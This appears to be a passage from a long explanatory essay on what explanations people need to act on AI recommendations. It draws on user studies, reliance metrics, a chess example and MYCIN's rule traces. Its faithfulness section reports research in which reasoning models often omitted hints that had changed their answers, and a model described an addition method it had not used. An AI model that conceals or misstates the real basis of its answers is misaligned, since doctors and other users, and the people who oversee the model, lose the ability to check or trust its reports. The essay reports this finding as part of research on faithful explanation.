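# What explanations people need in order to act on AI recommendations

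## What a recommendation leaves the user to work out

Many AI systems advise people who then decide for themselves what to do. They suggest a drug dose to a doctor, a course placement to a teacher, or a move to a chess player. The early ones were expert systems, which apply rules obtained from human specialists, and many were used in medicine. Most newer ones learn from data, and some hold conversations.

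A recommendation is an action or answer that a system proposes and a person may accept, change or reject. An explanation is anything the system supplies, with the recommendation or after it, to help the person understand or act on it. The recommendation, the person's decision and the outcome can all differ. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, give an example in which a system recommends 30 mg of penicillin, the doctor prescribes 50 mg, and the patient's pain eases. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers, showed each a mock-up of an AI tool and asked what they would do with it. The participants described 60 different actions, which drew on 12 categories of information. Some actions took place on the screen, such as opening a patient's record, and others took place elsewhere, such as phoning a pharmacist. Some were only changes of belief. The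 actions go well beyond accepting or rejecting a recommendation, though they are what people expected to do, since the mock-up did not respond to clicks.

Most experiments let the user only follow or ignore a recommendation, which may come with an explanation. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) and *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) both describe the field this way, and the latter adds that conversational systems can also elaborate, answer objections and compare alternatives. Testing only whether users accept a recommendation is not enough for a decision like how to treat sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors have to balance intravenous fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure and drugs that remove fluid, and fluid that helps on one day may need to be removed later. Researchers have built several programs that recommend sepsis treatment plans, but according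 to Sivaraman and colleagues, none has entered practice, because of worries about bias and a poor fit with how experts already decide.

### Explaining the problem and explaining the system

Researchers use the word "explanation" for different things. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey, includes a definition that requires an accurate approximation of the system's own model and another that requires only a justification of the item recommended.

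An explanation of the problem gives the reason an action suits the situation, such as "This patient has a penicillin allergy, so use another antibiotic." It is correct if it is true of the world. An explanation of the system describes how the system reached its output, such as "The allergy field carried the most weight in the calculation," and is correct if it is faithful to the system's workings. Either explanation can be right while the other is wrong. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) describe a lender's program that refuses a loan and gives lack of collateral as the reason. If the applicant then produces collateral and the decision does not change, the explanation was unfaithful, even if lack of collateral is a sensible reason to refuse a loan.

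Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, points out that a person using a decision aid has two judgements to make. A doctor, for example, has to work out which disease is causing the symptoms and whether the program's diagnosis rests on sound reasoning. Explanations of the system help the doctor judge the program's reasoning, but the doctor's real task is to diagnose the patient.

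Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, express this mathematically for classification tasks. They define f as the function that gives the correct answer for each case, g as the function that gives the model's answer, and z as the model's error, which is 1 where f and g differ and 0 elsewhere. A doctor, judge or loan officer mainly wants to understand f better, but most explanation methods derive their content from g. They show that such explanations can improve a person's understanding of g, but not of f or z unless the person already knows something relevant about the task. For instance, a program may highlight a dark patch on a scan, which helps a doctor who knows where the prostate lies and that dark areas can indicate a tumour. Someone without that knowledge learns only which part of the scan affected the program's answer. The result applies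 to explanations computed from the model, so a system that also supplies facts about the disease can do better.

Few systems in the older literature have tried to explain what a recommendation leaves the user to work out. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, analysed 217 studies from a 2016 search. The most common stated purpose of an explanation was transparency, meaning showing how the system arrived at its advice. Helping users make good decisions came second. Most explanations covered only the recommended option. In 37 studies, users could ask why the system asked for a particular input, but only 13 let them ask why it had not given a different answer, and only 10 handled "what if" questions. The review deliberately excluded general knowledge of the subject that did not depend on the case in hand.

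### One chess move in four situations

A bare recommendation gives no help in four situations:

- The advice is wrong for this case.
- The advice was right, but its assumptions cease to hold before the person acts.
- Events after the action differ from those the person expected.
- A similar case arises later, with no adviser present.

A simple chess position contains all of them. Letters a to h name the columns of the board and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows, starting from White's side. White has a king on g1, a knight on d5 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on e8, a rook on a8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and a chess program recommends moving the knight to c7.

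A knight moves two squares in one direction and one square sideways, so from c7 it attacks both the king on e8 and the rook on a8. Players call this a fork. Black has to answer the attack on the king, and White then takes the rook.

The user therefore has to know that the gain comes on the move after the recommended one. Suppose Black's king goes to d7, where it attacks the knight. A user who sees only that the knight is in danger might move it back to d5, and Black's rook then gives checkmate on a1. Chessfox's *Back Rank Mate* describes this pattern, in which a rook or queen checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pawns. Black had this threat from the start. The knight move works because the attack on the king leaves Black no time to carry out the threat.

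A recommendation can be wrong for the user's actual case. Suppose there is also a black bishop on d6, which the user forgot when typing the position into the program. The bishop guards c7, so Black can take the knight there. The words "knight to c7" give the user no reason to check that square, but a user who knows that the knight must survive there for one turn will check it and see the bishop. That user must still find another move, because Black still threatens mate on a1. Chessfox explains that the usual defense is to give the king an escape square by pushing the g-pawn or the h-pawn one step. Here, pushing the h-pawn loses at once because the bishop also covers h2, but pushing the g-pawn works.

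A recommendation can rest on assumptions that stop holding before the user acts on it. In the position without the bishop, the user likes the advice but decides to play safe first and pushes the g-pawn to g3. Black's king moves up to d7. Knight to c7 is now a blunder, since the king can take the knight. But knight to b6 attacks the king on d7 and the rook on a8, so the same idea works from a different square. Remembering only the recommended move no longer helps the user, but knowing why it was good gives them a fair chance of finding the new one.

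**Unexpected events.** Suppose, in the original position, the user expects to win a rook for nothing. That happens if Black's king goes to d8, e7 or f8, because the knight can then escape after taking the rook. If the king goes to d7, it can move to c6 after the capture and cover b6 and c7, the knight's only exits from a8. White has won a rook but will lose the knight. It is still the right way to play, but the plan has to change. Black needs two more moves to collect the knight, and White should use that time to bring the king towards the pawns, since only kings and pawns will remain. Strong players get this wrong too. *Secrets of Trapping Pieces*, a chess.com article, examines a 1926 game of Mikhail Botvinnik, later world champion, in which a knight that captured on a8 was open to the same trap. It concludes that Botvinnik misjudged the position his combination led to.

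Some weeks later the user reaches almost the same position in a real game, with no program to ask. The only difference is that Black's rook stands on b8. Knight to c7 still attacks the king but no longer attacks the rook. Black's king moves to d7 and attacks the knight, while the rook threatens mate on b1. White cannot deal with both threats and loses the knight.

No other square would have produced the fork either, because a knight attacks only squares of the opposite colour to its own. A knight on a dark square can attack both e8 and a8, which are light, but b8 is dark, so no knight can attack b8 and e8 together. A player who knows this rule can dismiss the idea in a second. Nunes and Jannach left this sort of general knowledge out of their count.

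An explanation of the program's search would have helped this player little. An accurate report that the program had examined millions of positions and scored knight to c7 highest gives the player no reason to take the rook next, or to look again when the rook is on b8. Knowledge of the system matters much only in the case of the forgotten bishop, where the player needs to know which position the program had evaluated.

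### Woods's objection to the machine consultant

People have complained about bare recommendations since the first commercial expert systems. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods analysed an imaginary computer consultant. The user starts a session, and the machine controls what data the user enters and then offers a solution. The user may be able to ask for an explanation, usually just a justification of that solution, before accepting or overriding it. The designers consider the machine successful if its solutions are usually correct.

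In this arrangement, the person has to enter data and filter out bad solutions. Woods thought the filtering job was badly designed because the person is responsible for the outcome but can in practice only accept or reject the solution. Some users will always reject the machine's solutions and find reasons to call it unreliable. Others will hand the decision over entirely because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Woods called this a double bind of responsibility and authority. He contrasted it with referring a problem to a human specialist, who normally takes on both the responsibility and the authority.

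It is also unclear whether people can do the filtering. Woods used signal detection theory to split the skill into two parts: how well a person can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and how much evidence the person wants before accepting one. He admitted that very little was known about either, though later experiments on over-reliance (following a recommendation that is wrong) have filled part of the gap. Filtering takes expertise, which people maintain by practising the work that the machine has taken over. A user could solve each problem independently and compare answers, but that would mean doing the whole job twice and would not resolve the double bind.

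Woods quoted a description of a circuit-design program that lays out a chip but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer is supposed to fix them, but does not know why the program put the parts where it did or why the last wires would not fit, and so has to think the whole problem through from the beginning.

Drawing partly on studies of human advisers, Woods listed questions that a good adviser should be able to answer: What would happen if the user did x? Does x have side effects? How do x and y interact? What produces x, and how can one prevent it? What does x require beforehand, and what consequences must someone handle afterwards?

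The list fits the chess example closely. Knight to c7 requires that c7 be unguarded and that there be a rook on a8. The consequence to handle is the capture on the next move. A side effect is that the knight may get stuck in the corner, and pushing the g-pawn interacts with the plan because it gives Black a free turn. These are all explanations of the problem. Woods wanted the machine to supply such information as a member of staff would, with the person staying in charge.

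Woods's argument has weak points. The consultant was hypothetical, and he left readers to judge how closely real products resembled it. His evidence for the double bind came from decision aids without AI and from automated industrial plant. He also assumed that the person and the machine each have information the other lacks, so that together they can beat either alone. That is plausible in many fields but mostly false in chess, where programs now play far better than any human and a player who overrides one on general principles will usually lose by it. But a stronger program can still have the wrong position, and the player can see the bishop. The program's strength also doesn't help a player who has to play the next game without it. So there is still reason to answer Woods's questions even where the team is no stronger than the machine alone.

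Miller has restated the objection for current systems. He argues that a bare recommendation does not help users find other options, weigh trade-offs or understand the machine. Adding an explanation lets users understand the machine but only partly helps them weigh trade-offs, because it compares each alternative only with the recommended option, not with the other alternatives. Miller grants that a bare recommendation still has some value, since it adds confidence, perhaps unwarranted, when it matches the user's own judgement and may prompt a second look when it differs.

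### When a bare recommendation is enough

Explanations take time to read, and sometimes nobody needs one, most obviously when the stakes are low. Sreedharan and colleagues note the argument that Facebook makes millions of page suggestions and no users ask for reasons. Miller likewise accepts that plain recommendations may be best for decisions made at scale. He reserves his own alternative, in which the system gives evidence for and against the user's ideas, for medium- or high-stakes decisions where an accountable person has time to think. But even a trivial suggestion can come from a serious fault. Sreedharan and colleagues also recall that Facebook asked some users who had watched a video of an African man whether they wanted more videos of primates.

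A recommendation needs little explanation when the user has nothing left to do after following it. In one of Chessfox's diagrams, White moves a rook to d8 and gives checkmate. This ends the game, so a user who follows that advice doesn't need to prepare for a reply or remember a next step. An explanation would matter only if the user wanted to check the move or find a similar one without help.

In the remaining case, the adviser is always available. A player who can consult the program before every move doesn't need to know that the rook capture comes next, because the program will recommend it then. If Black's king moves somewhere unexpected, the program recalculates. Many people reasonably use navigation software this way for years. This works only while the adviser stays available and has the right facts. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that people ask for fewer explanations as they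 come to trust a partner over repeated dealings. A user would come to trust a chess program in this way after a hundred good moves in a row, but that trust would not protect them if the position given to the program left out the bishop.

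## Deciding whether to follow the recommendation

A system that has given a hundred good recommendations can still give a bad one, so a user has to decide each time whether to accept its recommendation. Experiments usually divide this decision into four steps: the user studies the case and gives a first answer, the system shows its recommendation, an explanation may follow, and the user gives a final answer. They rarely let the user accept only part of a recommendation, the way the doctor did when changing the penicillin dose.

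Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, is when the user overrides a recommendation that is right. Reliance is appropriate when the user follows the right recommendations and overrides the wrong ones. Trust differs from reliance because it is an attitude towards the system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, point out that someone may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice, and that someone else may have to rely on a system they distrust.

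### Counting correct switches and correct refusals

If a user's final answer matches a wrong recommendation, the system may have led the user to abandon a right answer, or the user may have made the same mistake before seeing the recommendation. Telling these cases apart requires the user's answer from before they saw the recommendation, which 20 of the 22 studies in the review collected.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that use it. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas, which in words are:

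- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = correct switches ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the recommendation was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = correct refusals ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the recommendation was wrong.

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right at the first attempt, while the system gets 80 right.

| First answer | Recommendation | Questions | Right at the end, recommendation only | Right at the end, with explanation |
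|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 76 | 79 |

With the recommendation alone, the user makes 12 of 20 possible correct switches, so RAIR is 60%, and 4 of 10 possible correct refusals, so RSR is 40%. The explanation raises RAIR to 80% and lowers RSR to 30%. The user's score rises despite catching fewer errors, because right recommendations are more common than wrong ones. A user who accepted every recommendation unread would have scored 80, and one who made every possible correct switch and refusal would have scored 90.

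RAIR and RSR exclude the questions that the user and the system both got wrong. The older measure of over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations that the user followed, includes them. In the example, the user followed 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations without the explanation, which included 10 shared mistakes and 6 cases where the user gave up a right answer. An explanation that exposed a shared mistake would therefore reduce over-reliance but leave RAIR and RSR unchanged.

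Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, would call reliance appropriate when the user follows whichever party is more likely to be right, given what the user could know at the time. They object to judging reliance by the outcome. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the system, even in the rare case where it proves wrong. They also show that good reliance need not mean good decisions. Suppose a system is right 10% of the time, and two people can always tell when it is right and otherwise solve the problem themselves. Both rely on the system almost perfectly, but a person who is right 80% of the time alone ends up 82% accurate, while one who is right 50% of the time ends up 55% accurate. Studies therefore have to report final accuracy alongside any measure of reliance.

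### Explanations that increased agreement

By 2020, several experiments had found that people made more accurate decisions when a system explained its recommendations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in these experiments the system alone was more accurate than the person and system together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the system is that much more accurate than people, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy.

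Bansal and colleagues therefore used systems about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The systems were right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants saw the system's recommendation with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a sentence or two of argument about the LSAT question.

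On beer reviews, participants working alone scored 82%. Those who saw the system's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, which was better than either people or the system alone. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer made no real difference, at 88%. The same held for the other tasks. Explanations tended to help when the system was right and, on the beer reviews and LSAT questions, to hurt when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either.

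### Checking an answer more cheaply than finding it

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a single decision only to the extent that it lets the user check whether the recommendation is correct. Checking also has to take less effort than solving the problem alone. Otherwise the user might as well ignore the system, or accept its answer without checking it.

The argument is strongest for problems like a maze, where a user wants to know whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. Finding one can mean exploring many dead ends, but if the system answers "yes" and draws the path, the user only has to trace the line and look for walls. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in mathematics, whose solutions are quick to check but apparently slow to find. The check can confirm that a path exists but can't rule one out, because if the drawn line crosses a wall, another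 path may still exist.

The explanation is no longer enough if the question changes slightly. Suppose the maze has three exits and the user wants the nearest. A path to the recommended exit does not show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld suggest drawing the shortest path to each exit. The user could then compare lengths, but would still have to trust that each path was the shortest one.

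A chess player can check that the knight move to c7 wins a rook by going through Black's four possible king moves. To check that no other move is better, the player would have to examine every alternative.

An explanation can prove that an answer is right without saving the user any work. If a program gives 95 as the answer to 36 + 59 and shows the working (6 and 9 make 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3, 5 and 1 make 9), following the working takes as much work as doing the sum. Checking does save work when a program gives 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633. Finding them by trying each prime number in turn would take 24 divisions, while checking them takes one multiplication.

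Medical predictions are usually hard to verify. A system might predict that a patient will be back in hospital within a month, and list the patient's age, earlier admissions and kidney function as the main influences. The doctor can confirm all three in the record but still not know whether the prediction is right, because patients with the same record can have different outcomes. Fok and Weld make the same point about predictions that an offender will commit another crime.

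An explanation can expose a fault in a recommendation. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think this seldom improves decisions. Systems often go wrong for plausible reasons, which raise no suspicion. They can also be right for bad reasons, which may lead a doctor to reject a correct diagnosis. And a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to diagnose the patient from the beginning.

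Some medical advice is easy to check, though. If an AI recommends another antibiotic because the patient is allergic to penicillin, the doctor only has to check one line in the patient's record. How easy a recommendation is to check depends on the particular question and explanation, and fields like medicine and law include both easy and hard cases.

### How good is the evidence for this account?

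Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In the five where it did, Fok and Weld counted the person and AI together as better than either alone. In the 21 where it did not, the pair never outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. In the remaining three, the pair did well, but it was unclear whether the explanations had helped.

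The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld were sorting studies whose results were already known, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement. They count a quiz study by Feng and Boyd-Graber among the five successes, but Bansal and colleagues, a team that included Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it as a failure because the program alone outperformed top trivia players.

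*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports a direct experiment on over-reliance. It treats the user as choosing between solving the problem alone, checking the system's answer, and just accepting it. It assumes that users weigh the effort of each option against the reward for being right. On this view, over-reliance is partly a sensible way to save effort, and it should fall when checking the answer takes little effort compared with solving the problem.

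In one set of studies, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. In the first study, with 340 participants, half saw only the system's answer and half also saw a highlighted path. The mazes came in three sizes. On the small and medium ones, seeing the path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the large ones, which took effort to solve, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers had predicted an effect on the medium mazes too, so the explanation had to save people more work than expected before it reduced their over-reliance.

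Their other studies support the same conclusion. Over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check, such as a line drawn on the maze instead of written directions ("left, up, right"). It also fell when participants earned more for correct answers.

These mazes were a favourable case because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a path that went through a wall. A language model can argue for a wrong diagnosis without making a visible mistake. Still, Vasconcelos and colleagues compare the maze explanations to chess programs that show the moves expected to follow a recommended one. A player can go through those moves on the board and look for the mistake.

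Another way to reduce over-reliance is cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept a recommendation, for example by delaying the explanation. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods with positive results, but Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in one experiment it also reduced acceptance of correct recommendations. In principle, verification avoids this drawback, because checking a recommendation can give the user a reason to accept it as well as to refuse it.

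### Averages across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

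The combination of person and AI beat both when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks. At identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. It agrees with Chen and colleagues' proof that people can learn about a model's errors from an explanation derived from that model only if they already know something relevant.

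In October 2026, the same three researchers updated their analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find, read and combine 420 papers on generative AI. Almost none of these papers had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

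That new finding is weaker than it looks because it compares different experiments, and those with explanations may differ from the others in ways that affect the result. Explanations could also produce the same result simply by making people accept more advice from systems that perform better than they do. Only experiments that measure responses to right and wrong recommendations separately can show whether people are getting better at distinguishing them.

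### Recent experiments that separate right from wrong advice

Earlier studies suggested a trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people whose explanations included examples correctly switched to the AI's recommendation more often than people shown only which features mattered, but correctly refused it less often than people who got no explanation. Four experiments or sets of experiments from 2026 add detail, and they differ in how easily participants could check what the system told them.

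**Predictions about people.** Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain income. Participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and a short table of facts about the person, which wasn't enough to verify the prediction. Some also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

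No style of explanation changed accuracy. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Making the explanation more persuasive did not lead people to follow the prediction even more often. The extremely persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down, perhaps because people found them suspicious.

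**Used cars.** *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person saw 16 adverts with photographs and specifications, each with a verdict from GPT-5.1. The verdicts were right 75% of the time, and half the participants also got an explanation. Participants didn't give an answer of their own before seeing the verdict, so the results are rates of following and overriding it rather than RAIR and RSR.

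Explanations raised appropriate reliance, which the researchers measured as the share of correct final decisions. The odds of a correct decision were about 16% higher with an explanation. All of the gain came from people accepting more of the correct verdicts, 74.6% with an explanation and 69.9% without. They rejected 37.7% of wrong verdicts with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. So appropriate reliance can improve while people get no better at catching mistakes, as in the invented example above.

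Participants would also have done better by accepting every verdict, which would have made them right 75% of the time. The most accurate group, which got the most information, was right 66.9% of the time. When people overrode the system, they were more than twice as likely to change a correct verdict as to fix a wrong one.

Some participants in the experiment also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and one based on the specifications alone. When these agreed, people became more willing to accept the overall verdict and caught 25.0% of its errors instead of 37.5%. The researchers had chosen the adverts so that the system was right equally often whether the two verdicts agreed or not. People took the agreement as confirmation, even though both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

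**Visual puzzles.** In the first of three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered alone, then again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while confidence barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale of 1 to 5. The explanation then raised confidence to 3.81 without improving accuracy, which was 48.8%.

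In the second study, 100 people did similar puzzles with different kinds of help. None of the additions to the bare answer significantly improved accuracy. People who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, while those who saw a probability for each option corrected 37.5%. With only 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

Explanations helped most clearly in the third study. Eighty people each answered ten LSAT logic questions with help from a version of ChatGPT that was right on 60% of them. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read its explanations scored 72.5%, better than the AI alone. The people who read explanations accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5% in the other group, and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5%.

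Readers' ability to check the explanations would explain this result. The whole problem is in the text of an LSAT question, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the passage. A verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to check against the shapes. But the type of task cannot fully explain the result, because Cohen and colleagues gave another group the short expert explanations that Bansal and colleagues had used, and that group scored only 55.5%. The language model's explanations may have given readers more to check, although the study did not test why they worked better. The study was also small, and even its best group missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

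### Doctors with a biased system

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices as participants. Doctors know more about their task than novices do, so one might expect explanations to help them more.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how AI help, with and without explanations, affected the diagnoses of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without help, they were 73.0% accurate. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it also showed which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced it.

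In some cases, clinicians saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding explanations reduced the loss to 9.1 points, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. The explanations highlighted areas that had little to do with the disease, which should have revealed the bias, but most clinicians either did not notice or did not know what to do about it. As Fok and Weld would predict, finding a flaw in the model's reasoning did not give clinicians the right diagnosis.

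In *Quantifying the Impact of AI Recommendations with Explanations on Prescription Decision Making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive-care doctors choose doses of two drugs for patients described on a screen. Seeing an AI recommendation changed what the doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation of which patient features mattered did not change it further. Doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how much it influenced them, so such ratings are a poor way to measure its effect.

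The explanations in both experiments described the system. Neither experiment tested an explanation like one a colleague might give, such as "the patient has no fever and both ankles are swollen, so think of heart failure first," which a doctor could check at the bedside.

### When the stated reasons did not produce the answer

Language models can easily write that sort of explanation, but the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that led to its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities that people tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, useful if it helps them do what they want, and faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer. A model can write a plausible explanation that isn't faithful, because it has learned what good reasons look like from vast amounts of human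 writing.

Marusich and colleagues told GPT-4o to state its prediction before explaining it, so the written explanation cannot have contributed to the prediction. The model may have considered the same factors internally, but the text doesn't prove that it did. Its predictions were also the same in at least 55 of 58 cases whichever style the researchers asked for. The arguments became more forceful without any change in the evidence, so readers could not use their force to judge whether the prediction was right.

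Researchers can also design an experiment so that the explanations are written separately from the system that reaches the verdict. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, ChatGPT was told to justify a given verdict, either that a review was genuine or that it was deceptive. For the LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' study, one of the researchers wrote an argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. These explanations give reasons for a verdict but could not describe how a separate system had reached it.

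Models that write out their reasoning before answering do not necessarily give more faithful explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would see an argument for the answer but no sign that the model had been given a hint.

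Someone who only wants a true account of the problem often doesn't need the explanation to match how the system reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one. That isn't how it got the answer, but it is a correct way to add the numbers, and anyone can use it to check the result. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the user can verify the answer. A chess player can likewise use the explanation "the knight attacks the king and the rook" however the program found the move.

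Whether an explanation gives the model's actual reasons starts to matter when the user can't check the recommendation and treats the explanation as evidence that the system is reliable. Suppose a model recommends a drug because a note in the patient's file mentioned it, then writes two paragraphs about the drug's merits. A doctor who knows the drug well can judge those paragraphs directly, but one who doesn't will probably take them as a sign that the model weighed the options, when it only repeated the note. If the note was wrong, the recommendation is wrong too, and the explanation gives the doctor no reason to check the note.

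Faithfulness also matters to anyone who will use the system repeatedly. Knowing that a model copies suggestions from the file helps a doctor predict when it will fail next, which a sound medical argument for one prescription would not do.

Finally, an explanation can be accurate and still mislead by leaving something out. In Fok and Weld's example, a film review praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. A program labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The highlights are real quotations, and they may well be what led to the program's answer, but only someone who reads the whole review will see that the label is wrong.

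## Explaining why a rule or procedure works

MYCIN, a medical expert system developed at Stanford in the 1970s, could accurately describe how it reached a conclusion but could not explain why the conclusion made medical sense. It advised doctors on diagnosing and treating bacterial infections. Researchers had written its rules with doctors' help. Each rule had conditions, a conclusion and a number showing how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. To identify an organism, MYCIN found the relevant rules and tried to determine whether their conditions were met, either by applying further rules or by asking the doctor.

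The doctor could ask MYCIN for an explanation by typing WHY or HOW. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, such as the organism's rod shape, and prints the rule it is trying to apply. Under this rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the bacterial family Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves one step up its chain of reasoning and replies that it needs the category to identify the organism.

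HOW moves down the chain of reasoning. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN cites another rule. When the doctor then asks about the result of a staining test, MYCIN replies, "You said so," and gives the number of the question the doctor answered. MYCIN can answer these queries because it keeps a tree of its goals during the consultation. Under each goal, it records the question it asked, the rules it tried and why any of them failed.

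Researchers call this kind of explanation a trace. It explains the system faithfully, because MYCIN builds it from the steps it took. A trace helps people find wrong inputs. For example, a doctor who had entered the wrong test result could use HOW to follow the reasoning back to the mistake. The chess player who left a bishop out of the position needed this kind of help.

### What the trace left out

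The doctor in this consultation still doesn't know why it matters where the patient caught the infection. Typing WHY a third time would not help, because MYCIN answered WHY only by showing which rule needed the information and what that rule concluded. William Clancey ran into this problem with GUIDON, a program he had built to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, he describes his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

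One of his examples is a rule about corticosteroids, which are drugs that weaken the immune system. It concludes that if a patient has bacterial meningitis and is taking corticosteroids, the cause may be *E. coli* or one of two other bacteria. Someone could explain MYCIN's interest in corticosteroids in three ways:

- **Trace:** MYCIN asked about corticosteroids because this rule needs the answer.
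- **Justification:** Corticosteroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection.
- **Strategy:** Once the meningitis appears to be bacterial, look for anything that widens the range of possible causes.

MYCIN could give only the trace, because the justification, which is an explanation of the problem, was never in the program. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example, a MYCIN rule that recommends two antibiotics together, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside. The rule does not include the fact that the two reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. Experts know this, but a novice might reasonably decide that one antibiotic is enough.

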